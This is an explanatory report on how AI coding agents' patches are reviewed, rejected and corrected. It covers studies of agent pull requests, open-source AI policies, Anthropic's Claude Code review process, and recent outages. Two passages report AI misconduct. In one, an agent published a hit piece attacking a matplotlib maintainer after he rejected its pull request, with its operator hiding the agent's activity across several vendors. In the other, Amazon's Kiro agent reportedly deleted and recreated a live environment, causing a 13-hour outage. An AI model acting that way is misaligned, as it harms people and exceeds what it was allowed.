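Even the link to hasty patching is uncertain, because the organisations didn't mention it in their public explanations. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, citing Fox Business, reports that an FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that day. The release might have contained security fixes, but the official isn't reported to have said so,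 and the bank called the incident isolated.

There may also have been only one bank outage, at JPMorgan. Forlini writes that Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages too. But Bank of America said its systems had been running normally, and Wells Fargo had no immediate comment, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan resolves ‘technical issue’*. JPMorgan said other banks were affected only in their dealings with JPMorgan.

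The NSA attributed its trouble to planned maintenance, as reported in *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). This is compatible with the account from Warner's office but doesn't confirm it, since planned maintenance often includes installing security patches but can also involve other work. Officials traced the FAA's failure to a routine router upgrade in Arkansas.

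The best support from a named official comes from Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Clayton said the authorities had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. But he was speaking about the outages in general, and that explanation fits some of them badly.

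The defect that caused the Microsoft 365 outage came from an earlier fix for the servers that direct traffic to the service, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. He didn't describe it as a security fix, and Microsoft hadn't rushed it. The company began rolling it out in July, took several weeks to do so, and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft also ruled out AI tools as a cause, El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports.

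Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: reduced capacity during maintenance, extra traffic moved over from Teams, and the busiest hours in North America. The servers could normally have handled all three at once, but with the defect they stopped responding. The system then sent their traffic to other servers, which also failed. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were down.

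Microsoft had run load tests before the release, but mostly on older machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. A load test on the newer machines might have exposed it. A slower rollout would probably not have exposed it in July, since the change had already survived three months of normal use.

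## How agents' patches are rejected and corrected

Maintainers review agents' patches without the known answers that benchmarks use, and anyone can see their decisions on GitHub. Most studies of those decisions use AIDev, a public dataset that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan released in 2025. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset contains 932,791 pull requests that coding agents created between January and August 2025. Researchers usually keep only projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), which leaves 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

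The merge rate depends on whether researchers include pull requests that are still open. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, count them as not merged and report that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues exclude them, which raises the agents' rate to about 77%, compared with 82.6% for people. For Copilot alone, excluding them raises the rate from 43% to 55%. Codex also raises the average, because it wrote about two thirds of the pull requests and projects merged 85.8% of those they decided on, compared with 58% for the other four agents combined.

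These agents all predate August 2025, and current ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes. The dataset is more useful for showing what a merge or a rejection means.

### What a closed or merged pull request shows

The most direct study of how agents' patches are rejected and corrected is *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, by Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026). AIDev projects with at least 500 stars had 9,799 closed pull requests with at least one human comment. The researchers read 717 of these, along with the comments, check results and later commits, to work out why each was merged or rejected.

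The researchers read 353 rejected pull requests and found that 126 (35.7%) showed a visible failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) ended for workflow reasons, such as somebody else having already made the change, nobody following it up, or the pull request being only a trial. The researchers couldn't find a reason for the remaining 117 (33.1%).

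A closed pull request can therefore contain good code. Suppose two employees of the shop each assign the crashing report to an agent, and both agents fix it well. The reviewer merges one patch and closes the other, which counts as a rejection.

Peralta and colleagues conclude that agents' failures don't cause most rejections, but their numbers don't establish that. Agents' failures account for 53% of the 236 rejections with a known reason, and for between 36% and 69% of all rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were also failures. It is also odd that so many rejections have no visible explanation, since the researchers kept only pull requests with human comments. The comments may have been about something else, but the paper doesn't explain this, so "human-reviewed" is a loose description of the sample.

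Reviewers sometimes correct an agent's patch before it is merged, so a merge does not prove that the agent's original code was good. Among the 364 merged pull requests, reviewers got the agent to revise its patch in 28 cases and added their own commits in another 28, together 15.4% of the total. Most of these corrections concerned missing tests, the settings of automated checks or the project's conventions, and they seldom concerned the main function of the patch. Corrections were much more common for some agents than for others. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167.

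Codex may not have got all 166 patches right by itself, because the person who assigned the task could have corrected the patch before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub. Peralta and colleagues also point out that the agents worked in different projects, some with stricter reviews than others.

Some merged patches also have faults that nobody corrected. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns associated with vulnerabilities, on 675 security-related pull requests from AIDev. They counted only warnings that were absent before the agent's changes. Their figures for the five agents add up to warnings in 51 of 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). Some warnings will be false alarms, but if reviewers had been filtering out this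 kind of fault, warnings should have been noticeably less common in merged patches than in rejected ones.

### Comparing the reasons for rejection

Other researchers have read rejected pull requests from AIDev and sorted them by reason. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600, of which 562 were still accessible. For *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 rejected bug fixes. They left out Codex because they couldn't tell how much of each fix Codex had contributed. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and another 109 from people. Rabbi and colleagues read all 219 rejections in their security sample.

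The table covers only agents' pull requests. Ehsani and colleagues calculated their percentages from all 600 pull requests, but the table shows percentages of the 562 that they could classify.

| | Ehsani and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues | Rabbi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of change | Any | Bug fixes | Any | Security |
| Rejections classified | 562 | 306 | 545 | 219 |
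| No clear reason | Counted as abandoned | 49.3% | 69.0% | 38.8% |
| Abandoned or inactive | 40.6% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Duplicate or replaced | 25.3% | 5.9% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Failed checks | 17.6% | 6.9% | No category | 4.1%, including missing tests |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 6.0% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Too large | No category | No category | 1.5% | None |

Much of the variation comes from how the studies define their categories. Ehsani and colleagues call a pull request abandoned if it closed without meaningful human interaction, so their 40.6% includes both requests that expired and those that somebody closed without comment. The other studies count these separately. Adding the two rows gives 66.7% for bug fixes, 76.5% in Nakashima's sample and 51.1% for security. Most rejections in these three samples therefore came without any recorded judgement of the code. Maintainers often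 reject people's pull requests without explanation too, as Nakashima and colleagues found for 62.4% of such rejections.

Rejections for inactivity are partly due to one agent's settings. Devin can close its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and it accounts for 35 of the 41 inactive pull requests in Nakashima's sample. A correct patch by Devin can end up rejected because the only reviewer was on holiday for two weeks.

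Failed checks are also hard to compare across the studies. Ehsani and colleagues seem to have counted them even when no reviewer mentioned them, while Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the discussion. If a maintainer silently closed a patch with failing tests, Ehsani and colleagues would list it under failed checks, and Nakashima and colleagues would list it under no clear reason. Different categories can't explain every difference in the results, though. Duplicates make up 25.3% of one sample and 9.2% of another from the same dataset, and neither paper explains the gap.

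The figures for wrong code may be too low, because some unexplained rejections could also be due to bugs. The share is highest for security patches, perhaps because maintainers examine them more closely or explain more of their decisions about them.

Size is rarely the stated reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. Nakashima and colleagues found eight rejected agent pull requests that reviewers or contributors considered too large, seven of them by Claude Code, but none among those written by people. They list excessive size as one of seven reasons found only for agents. This is weak evidence of a difference, because even if people's rejections had the same 1.5% rate as agents', a sample of 109 would contain no such case about one time in five.

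Large patches may be merged less often even when no one objects to their size. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines than merged ones, though the difference was fairly small (a Cliff's delta of 0.17). Unmerged pull requests also tended to fail more checks, and that difference was somewhat larger (0.24). Ehsani and colleagues filed at least one complaint about size under unwanted features, so any others filed that way would not be identifiable from their table.

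Missing tests hardly appear in these lists. Only Rabbi and colleagues have a category for them, and it also includes failed tests. Yet in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 51.0% of the 239 reviewers said they postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if it changes behaviour without adding tests. Both findings can be true, because a pull request that everyone postpones is eventually recorded as inactive instead of as missing tests. Reviewers also add missing tests themselves, and those patches count as merged.

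### The reviewer's options

A reviewer who doesn't want to merge a patch as it stands can ask the agent to revise it, edit it herself, ask for a smaller one, reject it with a reason or close it unread. No study has compared the results of these options, so the advice here rests mostly on judgement, informed by the cases above.

Asking for a revision makes sense when the approach is right and the reviewer can say exactly what is wrong. An agent can probably carry out a request like "An order of exactly 100 euros should cost 90, and a test should check this", and the reviewer can easily confirm the result. A vague request like "Please handle edge cases better" is likely to produce more code without settling which cases matter. Ehsani and colleagues found nine pull requests that failed because the agent kept misunderstanding or ignoring instructions, sometimes over several rounds. If a second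 attempt misses the same point, it is usually time to try something else.

Editing the patch is better than sending it back when a correction takes less time to make than to describe. In primer/view_components, GitHub's library of interface components, a reviewer corrected a Copilot patch directly and merged it. The disadvantage is that the reviewer becomes a co-author of the patch. Renaming a variable hardly matters, but if she rewrites the discount condition, a colleague should check her version.

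It is worth a reviewer asking for smaller patches when the changes can work independently. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". But splitting a patch also has risks. If the shop's reviewer separates the change to average order values from the change that makes the marketing program skip customers with no orders, the team has to merge the marketing change first, or the program will send those customers the vouchers.

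Some patches aren't worth improving, because the project doesn't want the feature, another patch already does the job or the design is wrong. It's best to reject these with a short reason. Rabbi and colleagues suggest tags such as "risk", "test" or "design", which take seconds to add. The explanation is mainly for the person who assigned the task, who might otherwise have the agent submit the same patch again. One respondent's team also adds corrections from reviews to the agent's instruction file, so that later sessions start with them.

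Closing a pull request unread is reasonable when its title or origin shows that it shouldn't be merged. One in Ehsani's sample was marked "testing DO NOT MERGE", and others were in the wrong place. Looking AI-written is a weaker reason to close one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked about newcomers who seem to submit AI-written patches in passing. Only 12.6% of respondents would close apparently unmodified AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the contributor to show that they understand the change. Security patches need more care, because the vulnerability may be real even if the fix is useless. A maintainer without time for the patch should at least read about the vulnerability it is supposed to fix.

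### Who pays for another round

An agent can revise a patch in a few minutes, but the reviewer has to read it again each time. If each reading takes 20 minutes, three rounds take her an hour, more than twice the 26 minutes that METR estimated a person would need to repair a typical patch that had passed its tests. She can't know in advance how many rounds there will be, so she can easily ask for too many revisions.

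The extra work per review seems modest on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. But the number of reviews is growing too. In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

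Abujadallah and colleagues tried to measure the effort spent on unused bug fixes by four agents. Projects rejected 46.4% of the agents' fixes. Rejected fixes received a median of one to 4.5 comments, depending on the reason for rejection, which is about the same as the median of two for merged fixes. Their conclusion that almost half of all comments are wasted goes too far, because a comment that explains why a fix is wrong is useful. The waste is clearer for fixes that had become irrelevant, which still received a median of three comments.

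In a company, the employer pays for both the agent and the reviewer, so it has a reason to care about their combined cost. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and the person who sends them a patch doesn't pay for their time. One respondent considered it unfair when a patch "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

Reviewers respond by asking for more before they start a review. Two thirds (66.5%) want an AI-written pull request to pass its automated checks, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Some also give less educational feedback, and one said they had stopped writing long educational comments on patches that look like unedited AI output.

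This shifts part of the burden to human newcomers, who need those comments most. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Such an estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, but overloaded maintainers are probably less patient with strangers than they were before.

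### Rules in open-source projects

Many projects set rules for AI-written patches rather than leaving decisions to individual reviewers. The Linux kernel's rules are among the most detailed. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows AI-written code but requires a person to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. That person also adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. An agent must not add this line or send anything to maintainers itself.

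An AI assistant that looks for bugs must also try to reproduce any nontrivial bug it finds, and must then write a fix and check that it works. It has to say what it couldn't test. According to the documentation, maintainers currently lose too much time to unverified reports and untested fixes.

The Linux kernel's disclosure rule lasted less than a year. An earlier version of the kernel documentation required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent's name and model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that the model's name was free advertising and gave maintainers little information. In October the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the current rules don't mention it.

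The Linux kernel stopped requiring developers to disclose AI use mainly because few of them used the disclosure tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle had the tag, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because contributors who use a model don't use it for every change, but the gap is so large that a missing tag is weak evidence that a change was made without AI. Some contributors didn't know the rule, and others feared hostility if they followed it.

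Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that without some form of disclosure it would be harder to filter out careless or dishonest work, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. Torvalds has the better argument about the disclosure tag, since the people Pinchart worries about are the least likely to add it. But reviewers can still learn something from how a patch was made, and the maintainers suggested that contributors explain this in the accompanying message.

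Other projects have different rules. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that Mesa, which provides graphics drivers, requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit, while the operating system NetBSD bans AI-written code. It also reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, because of worthless AI-written reports. A ban depends on contributors' honesty, as the kernel's tag did, but it gives maintainers a simple reason to close submissions they recognise as AI-written.

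Hora and Robbes, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found an AI policy in only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Projects with a policy therefore usually take a position close to the kernel's, which lets contributors use AI but requires a person to answer for the result. These findings don't support the claim in Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-written contributions.

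### The matplotlib episode

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. No person visibly took responsibility for it. The patch made a minor speed improvement and responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for easy tasks suited to newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

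The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In an excerpt quoted by jmason (2026), Shambaugh says that closing the request was routine and that the agent then wrote "an angry hit piece disparaging my character". He thought a person who found the post would probably ask him about it or look up the discussion on GitHub. He was more worried about what another AI agent would conclude from it, such as one gathering information about him.

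In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up to his post, Shambaugh reports that the news site Ars Technica's coverage of the incident attributed statements to him that he had never made. His website blocks AI agents, and he suspects that the journalists asked a chatbot for quotations and that it invented some when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

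According to another post by Shambaugh, copied on Longterm Wiki, the person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and its operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Because the operator is anonymous, it is hard to check this account or how much the agent did without instructions.

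Shambaugh closed the pull request because of who submitted it, so the closure isn't evidence of the code's quality. Reviewing more carefully would hardly have helped him avoid the attack. A maintainer in his position can link to the project's rule when closing a request, so that anyone who looks it up later can see the reason. The maintainer doesn't need to debate the decision with the agent. But only the operator could switch the agent off, and they left it running for six days after the post appeared, without explaining why.

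## How one Anthropic team decides which changes a person reads

Open-source maintainers can reject agents' patches, but a company that pays for the agents usually wants to merge most of what they write. It must either find enough reviewers or decide that some patches don't need one. The Anthropic team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has mostly done the second. Wang and two colleagues describe the procedure in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026).

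Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase. For each pull request, it counts the human approvals and comments and measures how long the pull request waits for a person. It also tracks revert and incident rates, because repairing bad code could use up the time saved on review.

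### From the author's machine to users

Suppose the shop's patch for customers with no orders went through this process. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and the style checks and shows the output. A second agent then reviews the patch without seeing the first agent's conversation, so it doesn't inherit that agent's reasoning about why zero is a sensible average.

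After the pull request opens, the usual automated checks run, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents also look for bugs in parallel. They compare the patch with its stated purpose and with the rest of the repository, so they might well find the marketing program if the shop keeps it there. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system posts only those that get enough votes.

The Japanese trade publication @IT summarised the whole procedure in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. It reports that each finding is labelled important, minor, or, if the patch didn't introduce the bug, pre-existing. The merge stays blocked until someone fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason. A separate security review can also block the merge.

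A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, then determines how many people must approve the patch. Once it has those approvals, the patch joins a merge queue, where all the checks run again on the latest main code with the patch applied. This catches patches that pass separately but fail together, such as one that renames a function and another that adds a call to the old name.

New behaviour usually starts behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users who have chosen the newest version, then those on the stable one. The patch's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the code or revert the patch. After an incident, the team asks which layer should have caught the mistake.

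### Changes that always need a person

@IT gives examples of the three levels of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automatic reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and system prompts (the model's standing instructions) | One |
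| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can send a change to a person even when the risk level doesn't require it. Some parts of the code always need human review, including billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's critique of the process (paddo, 2026). A billing mistake can take customers' money, a broken updater may be unable to deliver its own fix, and an edit to the configuration files can disable checks that every other change relies on.

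An agent's approval never counts as a person's in this process. Other teams may have to set up that rule themselves, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the number a project requires. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns of this and recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people a project names as responsible for particular files.

This method is weakest on risky changes that look harmless. A classifier could reasonably rate the shop's two-line patch low-risk, despite the vouchers. @IT's summary gives no error rate for either classifier. A team could estimate one by having people read a random sample of the changes rated low-risk.

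The process also lacks a circuit breaker, a rule that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval. That order seems right, because somebody now has to notice the rise and decide to act.

### Fifty rounds in one night

On this team, an agent often handles the work that follows a review. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the agent may have fixed a reviewer's finding before the code's author gets back. This reduces interruptions, but two agents can also keep responding to each other. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight.

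The team found that about 59% of the code the AI reviewer kept criticising had been there since the first review. Most of these problems therefore predated the repairs. The reviewer had overlooked them and was finding a few more each time, which suggests that a single pass can miss a lot.

The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. @IT reports that the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%.

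These numbers show that reviews finish sooner, not that they find more bugs. A reviewer that raised fewer objections would produce the same improvement. As a partial safeguard, the team collected pull requests that had caused incidents or reverts, and engineers who knew the code identified the bug in each. The AI reviewer runs on this collection every day, and its score is measured whenever the team changes its instructions, tools or model. A more lenient reviewer should score worse, at least on the kinds of bugs that somebody has already noticed.

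### More merges and a smaller share of reverts

Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The figures are Anthropic's own, and because both are minimums, they don't show whether the total number of reverts rose or fell. For example, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5% of them, it reverted 50. If it then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it reverted 60, even though the share fell by 40%.

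The share could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to review. The later pull requests may have been smaller or less risky, or the model that wrote them may have been better. Changes merged in September also had less time to go wrong before the post appeared on 15 October.

Reverts are a narrow measure of mistakes. If the team switches off a flag or repairs a fault with a new patch, the original change may never count as reverted. An error that nobody notices doesn't count either. The agent's incomplete patch for mruby, for example, could stay in a project for years without anyone reverting it. The team also tracks incident rates, which would help here, but its headline claim covers only reverts.

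In November, Anthropic also launched a commercial product, Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix problems and approve the changes that a team's written policy allows. Anthropic used the figures on merges and reverts to promote the launch, and Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) repeats them. Anthropic advises most customers to run the approval agent in an observe-only mode before they make its approval a condition of merging. It also warns that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

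The claim is some evidence that taking people out of low-risk reviews did not quickly lead to many broken releases, since that should have raised the revert share. It is much weaker evidence that the code has fewer faults.

### Less human review at another company

Outside researchers found a similar shift at a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

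The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, according to IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. People with twice the load probably don't read everything as carefully as before, though an approval without a comment doesn't prove a hasty reading.

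The rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat. This is the best outside support for the Claude Code team's approach, because He and colleagues had the company's records and the company took no part in the analysis. But flat rates have more than one explanation. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, human review may never have prevented many reverts, or the extra mistakes may have been of a kind that nobody had noticed yet. The study compared developers before and after they started using AI, which is a good way to estimate how much more they produced, but it did not similarly compare code that people read with code that they didn't.

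Recorded human review is much rarer in the public projects that Duma and colleagues examined. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, they report a human reviewer for 5,350 of 33,596 agent pull requests, or about 16%. But in the projects where they could compare agents with people, the shares were almost the same, at 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's. The low overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with which projects use agents, and how those projects work, than with who wrote the code.

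The 16% leaves out anyone who read a patch without leaving a record, and it includes some participation that isn't review. In the compared projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a style error. On human-written pull requests, the share was under 2%.

Developers report far more manual review. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for a report sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand a change's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

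CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers are overwhelmed, which is a reason for some caution. The 82% figure doesn't support that conclusion especially well, though. It is also compatible with the lower figures from records, since people may count a quick look as a manual review, and the respondents work in different organisations from those the researchers studied.

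### How well AI reviewers find bugs

An AI reviewer can report bugs that don't exist or miss real ones, and companies have published more about the false reports. When Anthropic released its reviewer to customers in March 2026, it said people had marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. The share of Anthropic's own changes that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

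Neither number measures how many bugs the reviewer missed. If a patch has ten bugs and the reviewer reports only two, none of its findings are incorrect, but eight bugs remain. Even the 1% may be too low, because a developer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. The Claude Code team found that when an agent is the author, it tends to act on every comment, including trivial ones.

The reviewer also doesn't check for everything that a person should. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, it focuses by default on bugs that would break the program in use and leaves out missing test coverage. It might catch the error in the shop's discount, but someone else has to catch the missing test at 100 euros unless the team instructs the reviewer to check for missing tests.

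The developer who writes as paddo has some rough evidence about missed bugs. He has Claude review his changes, then gives many of them to a model from another company. His logs over about five weeks include 51 reviews in which a second model examined a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude accepted as real when asked to check. One such bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong.

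He calls these numbers "a signal, not a benchmark", which seems fair. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews were of one large pull request. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to find a few of the bugs. The logs also don't show that using a different model made the difference. A second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, just as the Claude Code team's reviewer kept finding old problems in later rounds.

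His repeated tests are better evidence on that point. He gave models real changes from an existing codebase and graded the results with the tests from the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. In another case, a GPT-6 model repeatedly left out an instruction to the user that Claude Sonnet included in all 80 runs. So running the same model again doesn't always expose its mistakes. Switching models doesn't always help either, because every model he tried failed on one of the changes.

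This matters for the Claude Code process because, as paddo points out, the team's account never mentions a reviewer from another company. If five agents that vote on a finding all run the same model, they may share the misunderstanding that led to the bug, so their votes may not be independent. Relying on coding agents to review their own code is common, and 47% of respondents in LeadDev's survey said their organisations do it.

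### Should people read only the risky changes?

The argument for selective reading starts with reviewers' limited time. Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Nobody can read all of that carefully. Requiring a person to approve everything would mostly produce quick approvals and leave reviewers less time for billing code. Wang and his co-authors argue that a team should ask what could go wrong with a change and which check is best at catching it, instead of whether a person read it.

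Other companies have reached similar conclusions. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine changes. The system can approve clean code and block serious faults. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for human review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. Gill would have an engineer who owns the relevant area review changes to payments, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces.

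One objection is that teams are poor at identifying risky changes. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users. A team that doesn't track these defects can't tell whether its risk levels work. The Claude Code team at least collects its failures and uses them to test the process.

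The other objection is the loss of shared knowledge that Rahman and colleagues warned about. The Claude Code team accepts that no member has a complete mental model of Claude Code and says that no one needs one. When someone wants to understand part of it, Claude writes an explanation from the current code within minutes.

A model's explanation of the code is better than documentation that nobody has updated for two years, but it leaves out whatever the team never wrote down and helps only someone who knows what to ask. During an outage, an engineer who has followed the changes may suspect the right one immediately, while one who hasn't must rely on a model that may have written and approved the faulty code.

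Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval without comprehension meaningless. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Those experiments tested learning, not review, so they support the worry but don't show that reading only some changes causes the same loss.

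Calling such approval meaningless is too strong when the change only corrects a spelling mistake. The claim is more persuasive for a change to the training of an AI model, which is the kind of work Bodkin and colleagues have in mind. They propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody can, work on it would stop until somebody understands it. This would take far less time than having people read every change, because auditors would examine only a sample.

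The Claude Code team's rule is that whoever merges a change owns it, and for small and medium changes that person usually fixes any problem. An occasional audit would suit this rule, because it would show whether the owner could fix a problem without asking Claude what the change was for.

How many changes a team can safely leave unread depends largely on how easily it can undo a mistake. The Claude Code team can switch off a new feature within minutes, usually before most users have it. The shop can't recall vouchers once customers have them, so a person should read any change that affects who gets one, even if it's only two lines long.

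## The Amazon outage and the permissions given to agents

The Claude Code team's reviews cover changes that go through a pull request. An agent with access to a live system can also change it directly, so a reviewer may have nothing to read beforehand. This seems to be what happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. An engineer there was using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon develops and sells, when AWS Cost Explorer stopped working. Customers use Cost Explorer to see what they spend on AWS.

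### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service runs on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

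Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

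The two accounts agree that Cost Explorer failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China, that an engineer was using Kiro, and that the permissions in use were too broad. A spokesperson also confirmed to Reuters that the outage had affected a cost-management feature. Amazon later required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This suggests that nobody had been required to review this change.

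Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree about the cause, but both explanations could be right. The role allowed the agent to make a deletion, and if the sources are correct, the agent chose to do so. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon also didn't give the length of the outage in its public reply.

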